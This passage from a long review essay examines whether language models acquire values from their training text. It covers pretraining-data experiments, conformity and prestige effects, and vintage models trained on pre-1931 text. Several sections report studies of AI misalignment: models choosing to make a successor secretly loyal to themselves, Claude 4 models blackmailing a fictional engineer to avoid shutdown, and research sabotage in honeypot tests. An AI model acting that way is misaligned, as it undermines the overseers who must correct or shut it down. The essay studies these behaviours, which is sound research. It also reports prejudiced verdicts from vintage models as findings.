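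The study compared four language models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary web text. For the second, the researchers used a blocklist to remove documents about AI and about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the text, which they replaced by repeating other documents. The other two models learned from the ordinary text plus about 1% of machine-written documents, including news articles, research papers and film summaries. These documents showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly in one model's set and well in the other's, and gave the AI's reasons for rejecting the other course of action.

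The test had 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its own successor and can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. Tice and colleagues count the second choice as misaligned. They wrote extra documents for 2,671 of the situations, about 2,800 of each kind per situation, and none for the other 1,503.

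| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices in situations the added documents covered | Misaligned choices in other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are strong evidence against the genetic analogy. All four networks had the same training objective, and three of them shared nearly all their text, yet their rates of misaligned choices ranged from 9% to 51%. Memorised answers cannot explain the fall to 6%, because no added document described those situations.

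Copying by frequency doesn't fully explain the results either. Ordinary web text is unlikely to contain thousands of documents about each of these situations, so the added documents should have been the majority. An unbiased copier would have made the misaligned choice most of the time after learning from the bad examples, but the network made it only 51% of the time. On the other situations, the bad examples had no effect. Good examples changed the network's behavior much more than an equal number of bad ones.

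Perhaps the good examples worked because they agree with most text about honesty and loyalty. The network could then extend familiar norms to AI systems, whereas the bad examples required it to learn an exception. The network trained without text about AI fits this explanation, since it had little but general human norms to draw on and still chose better than the ordinary one. But the asymmetry depends partly on timing. When Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, they raised the base model's rate further. A network that answered at random would score 50%, so the scores of 45% and 51% may also partly reflect random answers.

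Next, all four networks went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless conduct, the network trained on good examples made the misaligned choice in 9% of the covered situations, compared with 34% for the ordinary network, so much of the effect of the good examples survived. However, the network trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, which no simple theory of inheritance predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily remove bad conduct that a network has learned to represent clearly.

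The survival of these differences is limited evidence about the developmental analogy, because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned users' harmful requests, and few rewards bore on power-seeking or deception by the AI itself. Under the cultural analogy, norms from the text should persist where raters gave no feedback, and they did. Tice and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning aimed at the same situations, which would be a much harder test. They also ran each condition only once, with small networks and forced choices, so the scores can't show how a capable agent would behave over a long task.

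Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of the base model's training was nearly as effective as including them throughout, even though it used about a tenth as many added tokens. The rate after post-training was 15.2% with the late examples and 13.2% with examples throughout. These networks therefore show little sign of an especially formative early period like human childhood.

### Examples, reasons and stated norms

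In tests published in 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat, while the blackmail test had the model working alone with software tools. They think that, without relevant guidance, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If they are right, this is another case in which norms from pretraining persisted in situations that safety training had not covered.

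Kutasov and colleagues then compared several ways of teaching better conduct. They measured misalignment with honeypots, staged scenarios that offer the model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmail or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the unethical option 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declined similar opportunities only lowered the rate to 15%. When the assistant also explained its ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these transcripts it fell to about 1%.

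They got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which users faced a dilemma and the assistant advised them. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to follow the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have. The improvement depended on the quality of the advice. Training on the answers without the rewriting step had almost no effect, and the trained model's rate was 19%.

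This is strong evidence that a model learns less from a bare example than from one with reasons. But the experiment did not compare a bare rule with the same rule plus its reason, and the instructions that produced the reasoning may have improved the transcripts in other ways. Women in Yasawa, by contrast, pass on their food taboos without agreeing on the reasons, but they have neighbours who notice when someone breaks one. A model that has only the text may need the reasons to work out where else the rule applies.

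Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on documents that resemble pretraining text. Some discussed the constitution, and others were stories about AI characters who behave well. Training on both kinds lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding about 12,000 stories that narrated a character's reasons and state of mind reduced the rates of blackmail and other misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

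Experimental models that recalled the constitution's contents better also tended to blackmail less, though a model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. The models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and even Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product, had this gap. Documents can therefore teach a model about Claude's values more thoroughly than they lead it to express those values as its own. All of this training came after ordinary pretraining, and Anthropic tested only its own models. The experiments therefore show that document-like text can change conduct, but not how much of a model's conduct originally came from pretraining.

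*Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (2026) objects that training of this kind cannot instil norms at all. A seller who accepts a norm of telling buyers about defects doesn't weigh honesty against the profit from the sale, because the norm rules out profit as a justification for silence. Training on documents that explain norms doesn't penalize breaking them, and the documents contain no evidence of what to do when nobody will notice.

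A honeypot score can't resolve this objection, because a model that gives honesty a heavy weight would behave the same in most tests as one that never trades honesty off against other goals. They would differ only when the temptation was large enough. But plenty of people who accept a norm also break it when the gain is large and nobody is watching. The objection may require more of models than most people manage when they follow norms, in which case a model's failure to meet that standard would not make pretraining unlike culture.

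### Whether a minority claim gets its share

An unbiased copier gives each claim a probability equal to its share of the text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training networks from scratch on math problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, all the errors of a given type followed a single false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

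When the incorrect solutions followed the consistent false rule, a network with 86 million weights assigned correct solutions 48.8% of the probability, or 49.3% when the competing solutions were equally long. Both figures are close to the correct solutions' share of the text. When the errors were random, correct solutions received 59.0%. Larger networks, with up to about 3 billion weights, showed a similar contrast.

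The usual way of measuring such a preference exaggerates it. Suppose half the texts give the right answer and the other half are evenly divided among ten wrong ones. A network that only copies these frequencies gives the right answer 50% of the time and each wrong one 5%. It will therefore seem to prefer the right answer whenever a researcher compares that answer with a single wrong one. Krestnikov avoided this by adding up the probabilities of all the wrong answers the error generator could have produced. With the simpler comparison, Krestnikov would have found a preference for the correct solution in 87.4% of cases.

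Krestnikov also let random errors outnumber the correct solution, in two training runs for each ratio:

| Wrong solutions for each correct one | Correct share under unbiased copying | Correct share the network gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% |

The correct minority received more than its share, which conformity would not produce. If the four errors all differ, each of the five answers has a share, p, of 0.2, and the sum of the squared shares, S, is also 0.2. In the formula for conformity with many variants, p − S is then zero, so conformity would change nothing. The correct solutions probably gain because a common set of rules produces them all, so learning to solve one problem helps the network predict the others. In cultural evolution terms, this is closer to a content bias, but one that favours consistency more than truth, so a consistent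 falsehood has much the same advantage.

When the false rule was consistent, its frequency in the text determined which answer the network favored. When the false rule accounted for 60% of the text, the smallest network gave the false answer more probability than the correct one in 72% of problems, and at 80% of the text it did so in 90%. These figures don't by themselves show conformity, because they count how often the false answer ranked first, and a perfect unbiased copier would rank an answer found in 60% of the text first every time.

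Competing norms seem more like consistent rules than random errors. Some people expect a dinner guest to bring a gift and others find gifts fussy, but each group has a consistent practice, with its own anecdotes and complaints. If Krestnikov's results extend to norms, a network should reproduce the two practices roughly in proportion to how often people write about them.

*Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) provides some evidence about opinions too. It describes training Llama 2 models on the distribution of people's answers to survey questions. Before this training, the chat version concentrated its probability on a single option, such as "A". Afterwards it spread its probability more widely and came much closer to the respondents' distribution. Training on only the most popular answer to each question worked worse than training on the full distribution. This shows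 that a network can learn how common different opinions are when the training text supplies that information, but the models were trained to predict how people would answer, not to give advice.

Rare material is a serious exception to proportional copying, because a model may learn almost none of it. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing about the people in the biographies when they made up 25% of the mix or less. At 20%, it recalled almost nothing even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost none of the facts when biographies were 30% of the mix, but about 80% of them when biographies were 40%.

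Gu and colleagues compare the network to someone packing a bag of limited size. It reduces its prediction error most by using its capacity on patterns that often help it predict the text, and until the biographies are common enough, patterns in web text help more. The frequency that biographies must reach is lower for larger networks. Near this threshold, repetition matters more than variety. When Gu and colleagues randomly discarded some biographies so that the rest came up more often, the network learned more facts in total. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a similar dependence on frequency in networks that had already been pretrained. How often a place or other named thing appeared was the best predictor of whether a network learned new facts about it, and the networks learned nothing about some rare ones.

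With a small community's norms, this could look like conformity, because a network short of capacity would use the more common rule even where the context called for the community's own. However, Gu and colleagues' smaller network had to store five unrelated facts about each of 320,000 people, whereas a norm such as "greet your elders first" takes very little capacity. The threshold probably matters most for long lists of local details, such as which fish a pregnant woman should avoid.

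### Sources that agree with the majority

All these experiments change what the text says. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, kept the frequency of each claim fixed and changed how the text presented it. They invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, such as birthplace, university and employer. Each set appeared in five biographies, written in a different style from those for the other set. After training Llama 2 on all the biographies, they tested which facts the model assigned a higher probability to in short, plain sentences that gave no hint of the source.

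The model preferred facts from newspaper-style biographies to those from novel-style ones 63.9% of the time and to those from social-media posts 60.7% of the time. It preferred facts from correctly spelled text to those from poorly spelled text 59.5% of the time, and showed no preference between newspapers and scientific reports. It still favoured newspapers when the test sentences were written like a novel, so style matching doesn't fully explain the preference. Larger models in one family had a stronger preference, and two Chinese models had similar preferences.

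Li and colleagues suspected that formal writing had this advantage because it agreed with most other text. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that gave different versions of people's lives. For some people, nine accounts from no named source agreed with the first group's version and one agreed with the second's. For other people, the two newspaper versions were the only evidence, and the model favoured the first group's version for them too. When the supporting accounts were evenly divided, it had almost no preference. The same method also changed the model's preference between styles. With even support, its preference for newspapers over novels disappeared, and when novels agreed with the majority nine times out of ten, it preferred novels.

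This result comes very close to the stronger prediction of the cultural analogy. At equal frequency, the model shifted towards one kind of source even though the question didn't mention a source. But the experiment concerns facts, and the preference was modest. The 63.9% score is how often the model gave the newspaper's version a higher probability, by any margin. The model also learned which sources to favour from their agreement with other text, not from signs that people respected them. Conformity would therefore be a better description than prestige, although the effect is indirect. A source gains credibility by agreeing with the majority, and that credibility can then make the model favour the source's claim where there is no majority.

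In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2.8 billion weights in two stages. They marked statements with random six-letter tags, so that the source had no features the model might already know.

In the first stage, the text contained definitions and questions with answers. Each definition gave a famous person an alias, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. If the definition had one tag, the answers about the alias fitted the person, so xyz had been a queen. If it had the other tag, the answers never fitted. The model could therefore predict the answers better by relying on definitions with the first tag and ignoring those with the second. In the second stage, the text contained only new definitions with new aliases, so nothing in it showed which definitions were right. Krasheninnikov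 and colleagues then asked the model about these new people. It answered better when the definition had the first tag, although it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well.

The effect was small but consistent across 20 repetitions, and it was noticeable only in models with at least a billion weights. The tags made no difference when they were right half the time. When they matched reliability 95% of the time, the model relied more on the tag than on whether a particular definition agreed with the questions about it, so a tag's good record could lead the model to accept a false definition. It remains unexplained why, on direct questions about who an alias referred to, definitions with a completely new tag did better than those with the reliable one. The model may have learned more about distrusting the bad source than about trusting the good one.

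The resemblance to prestige bias is only partial, because the model had direct evidence of each source's record and no one deferred to anyone. It behaved more like a hunter who copies whoever brings home the most seals. The experiment does show that a network can gain from favouring a reliable writer if one document helps it predict another, though it gains nothing from this while predicting the writer's own words.

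That route is more limited for norms than for facts. A birthplace in a reliable biography can help a network predict many other documents, and so can a correct claim about tides. But the claim that guests should bring gifts is confirmed mostly by other people saying it or acting as if it were true. A source of norms could therefore become reliable for prediction just by agreeing with most other writers, an advantage that a widely admired dissenter would lack.

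Whether the text presents a thought as the model's own also makes a difference. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each set expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or unlovable. They then used a questionnaire to see how much more often the models chose that belief in answers about other things, such as how they would cope with a setback or explain it. In three models, they presented the same sentences in four ways:

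| How the training text presented the reactions | Llama 3.1 (8B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 4 (E4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own replies | 22.0 points | 19.2 points | 18.9 points |
| Thoughts of a person named Sam | 16.5 points | 15.6 points | 15.4 points |
| The model's own thought record | 13.8 points | 12.8 points | 11.9 points |
| Examples on a therapy worksheet | 11.2 points | 11.6 points | 11.6 points |

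The Llama model's prediction error fell by a similar amount in all four cases, but the belief spread about twice as far when the model trained on its own replies as when it trained on the worksheet. Learning to predict a sentence and adopting the belief behind it are therefore partly separate, as critics of the cultural analogy would expect. But Sam's thoughts had at least three quarters of the effect of the model's own replies, and almost all pretraining text comes from someone other than the model.

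The training also affected behaviour. Models trained on their own replies to feel incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained to feel capable, on questions that both could answer. The belief became less distinct as Wu and colleagues replaced more of the training replies with neutral ones, and replies that expressed a rival belief weakened it more than neutral ones did.

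The experiment gave extra training to finished assistants, and a belief about one's own competence is not a norm. The four presentations also differed in layout, so whose thoughts they contained may not fully explain their effects. Still, the experiment gives some support to the cultural analogy beyond facts, because a model that learned to predict another person's reactions began to choose similar ones for itself. The experiment did not test prestige, because Sam was no more respected than anyone else.

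### Developers as the judges of prestige

Developers choose which sources a network will learn from before it can favour any of them. For GPT-2, released in 2019, OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and kept only those whose links had earned at least three points from other users. This is close to prestige bias in the strict sense, because the votes showed which pages other people valued. But the developers applied the bias when they filtered the pages. The network learned from the remaining pages in the usual way and did not respond to the votes.

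Quality filters more often judge the text itself, by features such as clear prose or resemblance to a trusted reference work. They favour some writers for their style rather than their standing among readers. Text can also be selected because training on it improves models' test scores. Tice and colleagues note that DCLM, the web collection they used, had been heavily tuned to raise scores on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Any manners or political assumptions that the favoured writers share can be passed on with the selected text.

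Gu and colleagues report that in the training text for OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, more than 95% of the tokens came from the web and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. Given their thresholds, a small network might learn very little from a respected source that makes up so little of the text, unless developers repeated it often.

In Tice and colleagues' experiment, filtering out about 9% of the training text cut the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 31%, without adding examples of good conduct or changing the training objective. This suggests that curators can influence a network's behaviour by selecting its text. But the blocklist filtered by subject, so the experiment did not test the effect of favouring respected writers. To measure that effect, researchers could filter the same web pages by two standards of quality, train identical networks on the two sets and compare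 the advice they give.

Filtering might also compound the preference that Li and colleagues found. Their models favoured formal, well-spelled writing even when it made up an equal share of the text, and a filter that keeps such writing increases its share. People who write mostly in dialect or in hurried messages could then lose influence both when developers choose the text and when the model learns from it.

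## Models trained only on text from an earlier era

Most experiments on training text change a small part of it. Researchers can also replace all of it with writing from another culture, and a very large amount is available from the past. A vintage language model is trained only on text written before a chosen date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) credits the term to the AI researcher Owain Evans. Comparing a vintage model with a modern one of the same architecture comes close to a natural experiment on whether a model's values depend on its training text.

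### How researchers build a model of the past

Researchers collect books, newspapers and journals from before the cutoff. Scanning software turns the page images into text, and filters remove later additions such as a modern editor's footnotes or a library's web address. Some developers also use only the old text to build a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Pretraining then proceeds as usual.

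A model trained only on text from an earlier era has no knowledge of later events to suppress. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained three small base models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918. Asked when the Berlin Wall fell, the largest model, with 349 million weights, answered 1896 and described a building collapse that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as one between dynasties.

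In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue that no prompt, such as an instruction to answer like someone from 1914, can remove a modern model's knowledge of later events. To avoid this problem, they trained Ranke-4B, a family of models with four billion weights each and cutoffs between 1913 and 1946, although prompting a modern model would have been much cheaper.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens had GPT-4o continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A separate network trained to estimate when prose was written dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century, even when GPT-4o had seen 20 period examples. A much smaller model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 matched the real passages closely. Extra training on period passages let a modern model fool the dating network, but it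 did not reliably fool experts. Asked to pick the authentic passage out of four, they chose the real one 56% of the time and that model's version 30% of the time.

Newer models imitate period writing much better. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-6 is told to write something from 1884, an automated judge usually dates the result to within four years. But the imitations exaggerate whatever differs most from today. Characters in imitation nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and the women are implausibly pious.

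Even a perfect impersonation of a landlord of 1914 would show only that a model knows a landlord's norms, not that its training makes it likely to favour them. Researchers can ask a vintage model a question that mentions no date, without assigning it a role, and see what the old text alone makes it likely to favour.

### talkie and its modern twin

In April 2026, Levine and colleagues released talkie-1930, a language model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because works published up to then are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a second model, with the same architecture and amount of computing, on FineWeb, a collection of modern web pages. The talkie-lm release page offers this second model for controlled comparisons.

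So far Levine and colleagues have compared the two models on ability. The models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy, but talkie did worse on general knowledge. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the overall gap. In a programming test, vintage models saw a few examples of Python, a language invented some 60 years after their text ends, and had to write new programs. They did far worse than modern models. All their correct answers were single lines or small edits, such as changing a plus sign to a minus in a program that encodes a cipher so that it decodes it.

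Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the twins' values. The closest result comes from Chronologic, a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Underwood and colleagues measured whether a model gave the authentic period answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones. On questions with a missing phrase or sentence, the base version of talkie did so 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. The training text clearly changed which writing each model rated as likely. However, the answers were long enough for style to decide many of these comparisons, so talkie may have rated the authentic answers higher because of their phrasing rather than the opinions they expressed.

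### Moral verdicts on undated questions

An experiment on people provides more direct evidence. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) found that talking to talkie weakened the belief that people used to be more moral. Participants' rating of how much people a century ago valued kindness and honesty fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. As part of the study, 240 people tried to predict the moral judgements of either talkie or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so the researchers first had to determine the models' judgements.

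The researchers turned 12 old survey questions into unfinished sentences. A 1936 Gallup question about married women earning money became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job although her husband can support the household, which the model had to complete with a verdict and a reason. Other sentences concerned contraception, abortion, euthanasia, the death penalty, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high office and police permits for guns. The researchers sampled 25 answers to each sentence at a temperature of 1 and gave priority to the most common verdict.

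The two models took opposite sides on 10 of the 12. Talkie called interracial marriage "unsuccessful" and claimed that racial differences were hostile to harmony. It considered spanking justifiable, though its answers on spanking and euthanasia were mixed. None of the sentences mentioned a date. Leibo and colleagues had predicted that a model trained on old material would absorb old norms about gender and authority, and these verdicts are the kind of evidence needed to support that prediction.

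The figure of 10 out of 12 overstates how far apart the models are because the researchers sought contested topics, drawing four of the questions from a list ranked by how much public opinion had changed. In 94 of 300 trial answers, GPT-5.5 judged the question itself, for instance how debatable it was, instead of taking a side, so the researchers made it choose between two options. Its answers therefore depend partly on that restriction and on its post-training. Running the same sentences through the base versions of talkie and its twin would remove both influences, and Yakura and colleagues suggest a comparison with the twin as a next step.

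There is less doubt that talkie's own verdicts came from its training text. Nobody trained it to oppose interracial marriage, and a modern developer who influenced it by accident would probably have pushed it the other way. If its values were proxies for success at prediction, as the genetic analogy suggests, they should not have depended on when the text was written.

Talkie's agreement with the public of the time is much harder to establish. It took the same side as the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup questions, and random guessing would match at least that many 36% of the time. Gallup's polls began only in 1935, and some of the questions were first asked in the 1950s or 1960s, so a mismatch could mean that opinion had changed by the time of the poll. It could also mean that people who published books disagreed with people who answered polls. Either explanation would be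 compatible with the cultural analogy, which predicts that a model will agree with its training text.

Participants also noticed that talkie endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups to be unequal. Many people in 1930 did the same, but a network that copies each context separately would produce this inconsistency even if every writer were consistent, because speeches about equality and articles about race would often come from different people.

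### Prejudice and spelling in the Polish models

Kocur's models had no post-training, so whatever they express comes from pretraining. Prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", the middle-sized model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure of antisemitic writing at the time. The largest model imitated a demographic report, with population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. A prompt like this names the subject and sets the tone, so it shows only that the prejudice is present and can be elicited.

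Kocur therefore also used neutral openings taken from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Of 2,577 continuations by the largest model, 320 mentioned such a group. Kocur read 32 of these and judged three to be prejudiced. That rate implies that about 1% of all the continuations were prejudiced, although a count that small leaves a sevenfold range of uncertainty. Five modern AI judges also failed to give a reliable rate. They scored 301 continuations by the same written criterion, and the highest rate of prejudice was 6.3 times the lowest. Without a reliable count for the model or the newspapers, nobody can say whether the model is more prejudiced than its sources.

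Polish publications of the period differed on whether to spell words such as *komisja* with a *j* or a *y*, and each tended to follow its own rule. In Lwów, one daily used the *j* in 5% of cases and another in 98%. The largest model used the *j* in 27% of cases in its own writing, compared with 33% in a sample of text it had not seen. After Kocur showed it four passages that always used *y*, the model used the *j* in 3% of cases.

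Unbiased copying within each context predicts this pattern, including the survival of the minority spelling. But the model's 27% has a margin of error from 12% to 43%. Under Kunst and Mesoudi's formula, moderately strong conformity (f = 2) would reduce 33% to 19%, which is also within that range. By contrast, naming the period in the prompt had almost no effect on two modern Polish base models, which used the modern spelling more than 96% of the time even when prompted to continue a 1905 newspaper.

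### Speaking from one position in a society

Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* invites readers to imagine a conversation with the collective consciousness of an era. Active History's *The Archive is Not a Toy* (2026) objects to talkie's tagline, "an LM from 1930", because it suggests that users are talking to someone from the past. People in the past disagreed, and a model that merges their views might not be able to represent any of them.

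Chronologic tests this by naming a writer or a kind of writer in each question. One question concerns Thomas Macaulay, the British official whose 1835 memorandum promoted English education in India. The model has to describe Macaulay's importance as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, would have. Basu's actual answer gives the credit to Indians. One of the wrong answers, taken from an 1882 British government report, gives it to Macaulay. Both are authentic old prose, so recognizing period style doesn't help the model choose between them.

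On questions that call for a short passage from a specified position like this, base talkie preferred the authentic answer 24.9% of the time, and its twin did so 13.6% of the time. Guessing would score roughly 13% to 25%, because each question had between three and seven wrong answers. When models wrote freely, the post-trained talkie scored 32.9 out of 100 on such tasks, ahead of GPT-4o at 26.0 but far behind GPT-5.6 at 71.7. Real period passages average 90 on this scale. The modern models use the position they are given. GPT-5.4's score fell from 68.0 to 54.3 when Underwood and colleagues attached the wrong writers to the questions.

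Training on old text therefore replaces all of a network's demonstrators without making the network resemble any one of them. A girl on Yasawa learns the rules of her own village, whereas Talkie learned from Quaker editors, colonial officials and patent lawyers. Some of the people it learned from died long before 1930, so its answers about working wives might reflect the views of 1890 as easily as those of 1930.

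Underwood and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure norms more directly. Researchers would select advice from a 1910 conduct book and measure how the probability a model assigns to it changes as they vary the year, country and genre named in the prompt. They might find that novels already treated some behavior as normal while conduct books still condemned it. No model yet scores well enough on Chronologic to make the results trustworthy.

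### What changes along with the culture

Changing the text also changes things that have little to do with norms, starting with how well a network learns. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary scanned text reached 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Web pages need no scanning, so talkie has a disadvantage against its twin that is unrelated to the era of its text. In the Polish collection, nine of 20 sampled passages were so scrambled, often because the software had mixed two columns, that Kocur could not work out the original wording. A weaker model may give cruder or less consistent verdicts, which could be mistaken for old-fashioned ones.

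Text written after the cutoff also gets into the training data. Talkie can describe some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested several vintage models on 1,744 historical events. By a lenient standard, the post-trained talkie could describe 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. Their model, TypewriterLM, has a cutoff of 1913 but could give some information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. They traced this to library catalogues that date every volume of a journal by the year the journal began.

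Leaked facts are easy to spot by their dates and names, but a later attitude to divorce has no such markers, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that later social values could have entered the training text undetected. Tice and colleagues found in experiments that documents making up about 1% of the text can change a model's choices considerably, although those documents all concerned one subject. However, leaks should make a vintage model more modern, so they more likely hid differences between talkie and GPT-5.5 than created them.

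Yakura and colleagues point out that surviving text over-represents literate people with connections to institutions. The collections used for training narrow the range of writers further. About four fifths of Kocur's text came from the digital library of one Polish university, and nearly 98% of TypewriterLM's came from Harvard's libraries. Web text has its own biases, but it includes many people whom no publisher in 1930 would have accepted. Some of the differences between old and new models may therefore reflect differences between published authors and the general public.

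### Modern judges in post-training

A vintage base model only continues text, and ordinary post-training would teach it to answer like a modern chatbot. Levine and colleagues therefore began talkie's post-training with questions and answers made from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopaedias of the period. This introduces a different bias, because talkie learned how to answer partly from etiquette manuals, which tell people how to behave.

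The later stages of talkie's training relied on modern AI. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged talkie's answers, and the average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Talkie then trained on conversations it had held with Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues concede that this made its behaviour less true to the period. A smaller, earlier version wrote in listicles after reinforcement learning. Yakura and colleagues describe the model that produced the 12 moral verdicts as having no instruction tuning, but elsewhere say that they used the instruction-tuned version, so it is unclear how much this training affected the verdicts.

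Luo and colleagues tried to keep all modern language out of TypewriterLM's answers. The model has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. For post-training, they built each example answer from a passage in an old document. A program then rejected the answer unless every word appeared in that passage or on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". Some answers were speeches copied word for word from parliamentary debates.

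The method still used some modern AI. Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people then checked them. TypewriterLM learned to write the questions for a larger set, and another AI judge filtered the results, leaving nearly 288,000 pairs of questions and answers. The method also controls vocabulary better than opinion, since someone could write a modern sentence about women and work using words from a Victorian sermon. But it prevents a modern model from freely composing the answers that the vintage model learns to imitate. It seems to reduce ability only modestly. In a comparison of answers, a version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model whose post-training used answers freely written by modern AI. Luo and colleagues did not test TypewriterLM's moral judgements.

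### Counting the views in the text

The evidence from talkie and the Polish models supports the conclusion that the values a model expresses follow its training text, but it shows much less about how the text sets them. Talkie may express disapproval of interracial marriage because most writers on the subject before 1931 disapproved, because the respected ones did, or because people who approved seldom wrote about it. Nobody has counted how often each view appears in the text. Yakura and colleagues chose one answer per question, usually from the more common side, which hides whether a model expresses disapproval 60% or 95% of the time. To detect conformity, researchers would have to compare the full set of 25 answers with the share of each view in the training text.

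Prestige is even harder to isolate, because publishers and librarians favoured respected writers before any model was trained on their work. Researchers would need two views that were about equally common in the surviving text, one found mainly in admired books and the other in obscure ones. They could then test which view the model expresses more often when the prompt doesn't suggest a source.

The verdicts also don't show that talkie holds the values it expresses. Pretraining rewards completing sentences, so a verdict may only predict what a writer of the time would have written. With a modern model, researchers can check whether its predictions of what people would say differ from its own recommendations. GPT-5.5 can report what Americans thought of working wives in 1936 and still recommend something else. In talkie, both the report and the recommendation come from the same text, so they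 will usually agree. A better test would use foreign customs that the old books describe at length. Researchers could ask talkie how families in the Ottoman Empire arranged marriages and then, without naming a country, ask it to advise a young couple.

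## Tests of conformity, prestige and cultural values in finished models

Most researchers who test language models work with finished assistants, whose developers usually keep the training text secret. The researchers cannot count how often a view appears in that text, so they put social information in the prompt instead. They might tell the model that five other people answered B, or that a manuscript's author works at Harvard. The model's weights do not change during the conversation, so if it switches to B, the switch does not carry over to a new one. Conformist transmission and prestige bias, however, are claims about what a learner acquires and keeps, which for a network means what training leaves in its weights. Prompt experiments therefore provide only indirect evidence about the cultural analogy.

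### Following a group within a conversation

*Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapted Asch's experiment as a transcript. Several participants gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model could answer correctly alone, and then the model answered. Every model tested sometimes switched to the group's answer. When the participants gave different wrong answers, adding more participants made little difference, so the format alone did not cause the errors. Models switched more often on questions they had been less confident about. Across 57 subject areas, the correlation between Llama 3's accuracy and its conformity was −0.78.

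The study also compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning reduced conformity in all four model families, by a lot in Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and by less in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. The tendency was therefore already there after pretraining. But conformity in a base model has a simple explanation, because after five participants in a transcript have said "B", "B" is a good guess for the sixth. Repetition of the letter also seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the separate answers with a single sentence saying that everyone had chosen B, the models conformed less, although the information was the same.

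Those were small models from 2024, but much stronger ones still conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested six, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Each model filled a gap in a sentence 100 times to show which words it tended to use. It then chose between two words, first alone and then after reading that other participants had all picked the one it had used less often.

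If the model had sometimes used that word unprompted, the word's share rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. If the model had never used the word but it meant nearly the same as the model's favourite, its share rose by 30 points with ten participants. The share did not rise for words with a very different meaning. Nearly all the growth came with the first five participants.

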